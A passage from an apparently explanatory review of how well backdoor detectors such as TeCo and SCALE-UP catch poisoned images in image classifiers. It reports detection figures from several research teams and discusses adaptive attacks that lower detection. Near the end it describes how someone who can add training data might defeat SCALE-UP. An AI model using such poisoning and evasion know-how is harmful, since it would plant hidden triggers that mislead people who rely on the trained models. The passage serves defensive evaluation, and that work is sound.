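| With both | 82.6% / 69.7% / 0.206 | 97.2% / 100% / 0.294 |
| With a target that depends on the source class | 77.9% / 97.5% / 0.019 | 95.7% / 100% / 0.136 |

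With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, an F1 of 0.019 and the reported precision imply that TeCo caught about 1% of the triggered images in the partial-trigger test while flagging about 5% of the clean ones. On GTSRB, the attacker lowered detection without a trade-off, since accuracy rose and every attack succeeded fully.

The methods do not explain all of these results. TeCo was already weak on the ordinary patch, and correctly labelled triggered images improved detection on CIFAR-10 but worsened it on GTSRB. The partial-trigger tests also replaced the patch with a cartoon across the whole image, so they changed two things at once.

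The results conflict with those of Hou and colleagues on Adap-Patch, which combines correctly labelled triggered images with partial triggers. Hou and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.948 for TeCo on CIFAR-10, while Mo and colleagues measured 0.025. The networks and thresholds differ, but the gap is so large that a third test is needed. Two of the researchers behind *TED-LaST* also worked on IBD-PSC, and the paper promotes a rival detector, so it is not a fully independent check on TeCo.

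SCALE-UP does somewhat better against these data-only attacks. Lin and colleagues found that, with classes of equal size, it caught about 80% of the poisoned images in both attacks, while also flagging 30% of the clean images for Adap-Patch and 22% for Adaptive-Blend. When one class was ten times as large as the others, it caught 51% of the poisoned images for Adap-Patch and 41% for Adaptive-Blend.

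A more direct attack on SCALE-UP may not require control of training either. The term that Guo and colleagues added to the loss has the same form as ordinary training on amplified triggered images with correct labels, and someone who can add data to the training set could supply such images. None of these teams reports testing this, so it is unclear whether only a dishonest model supplier could cause SCALE-UP's worst result or whether anyone who can contribute data could too.
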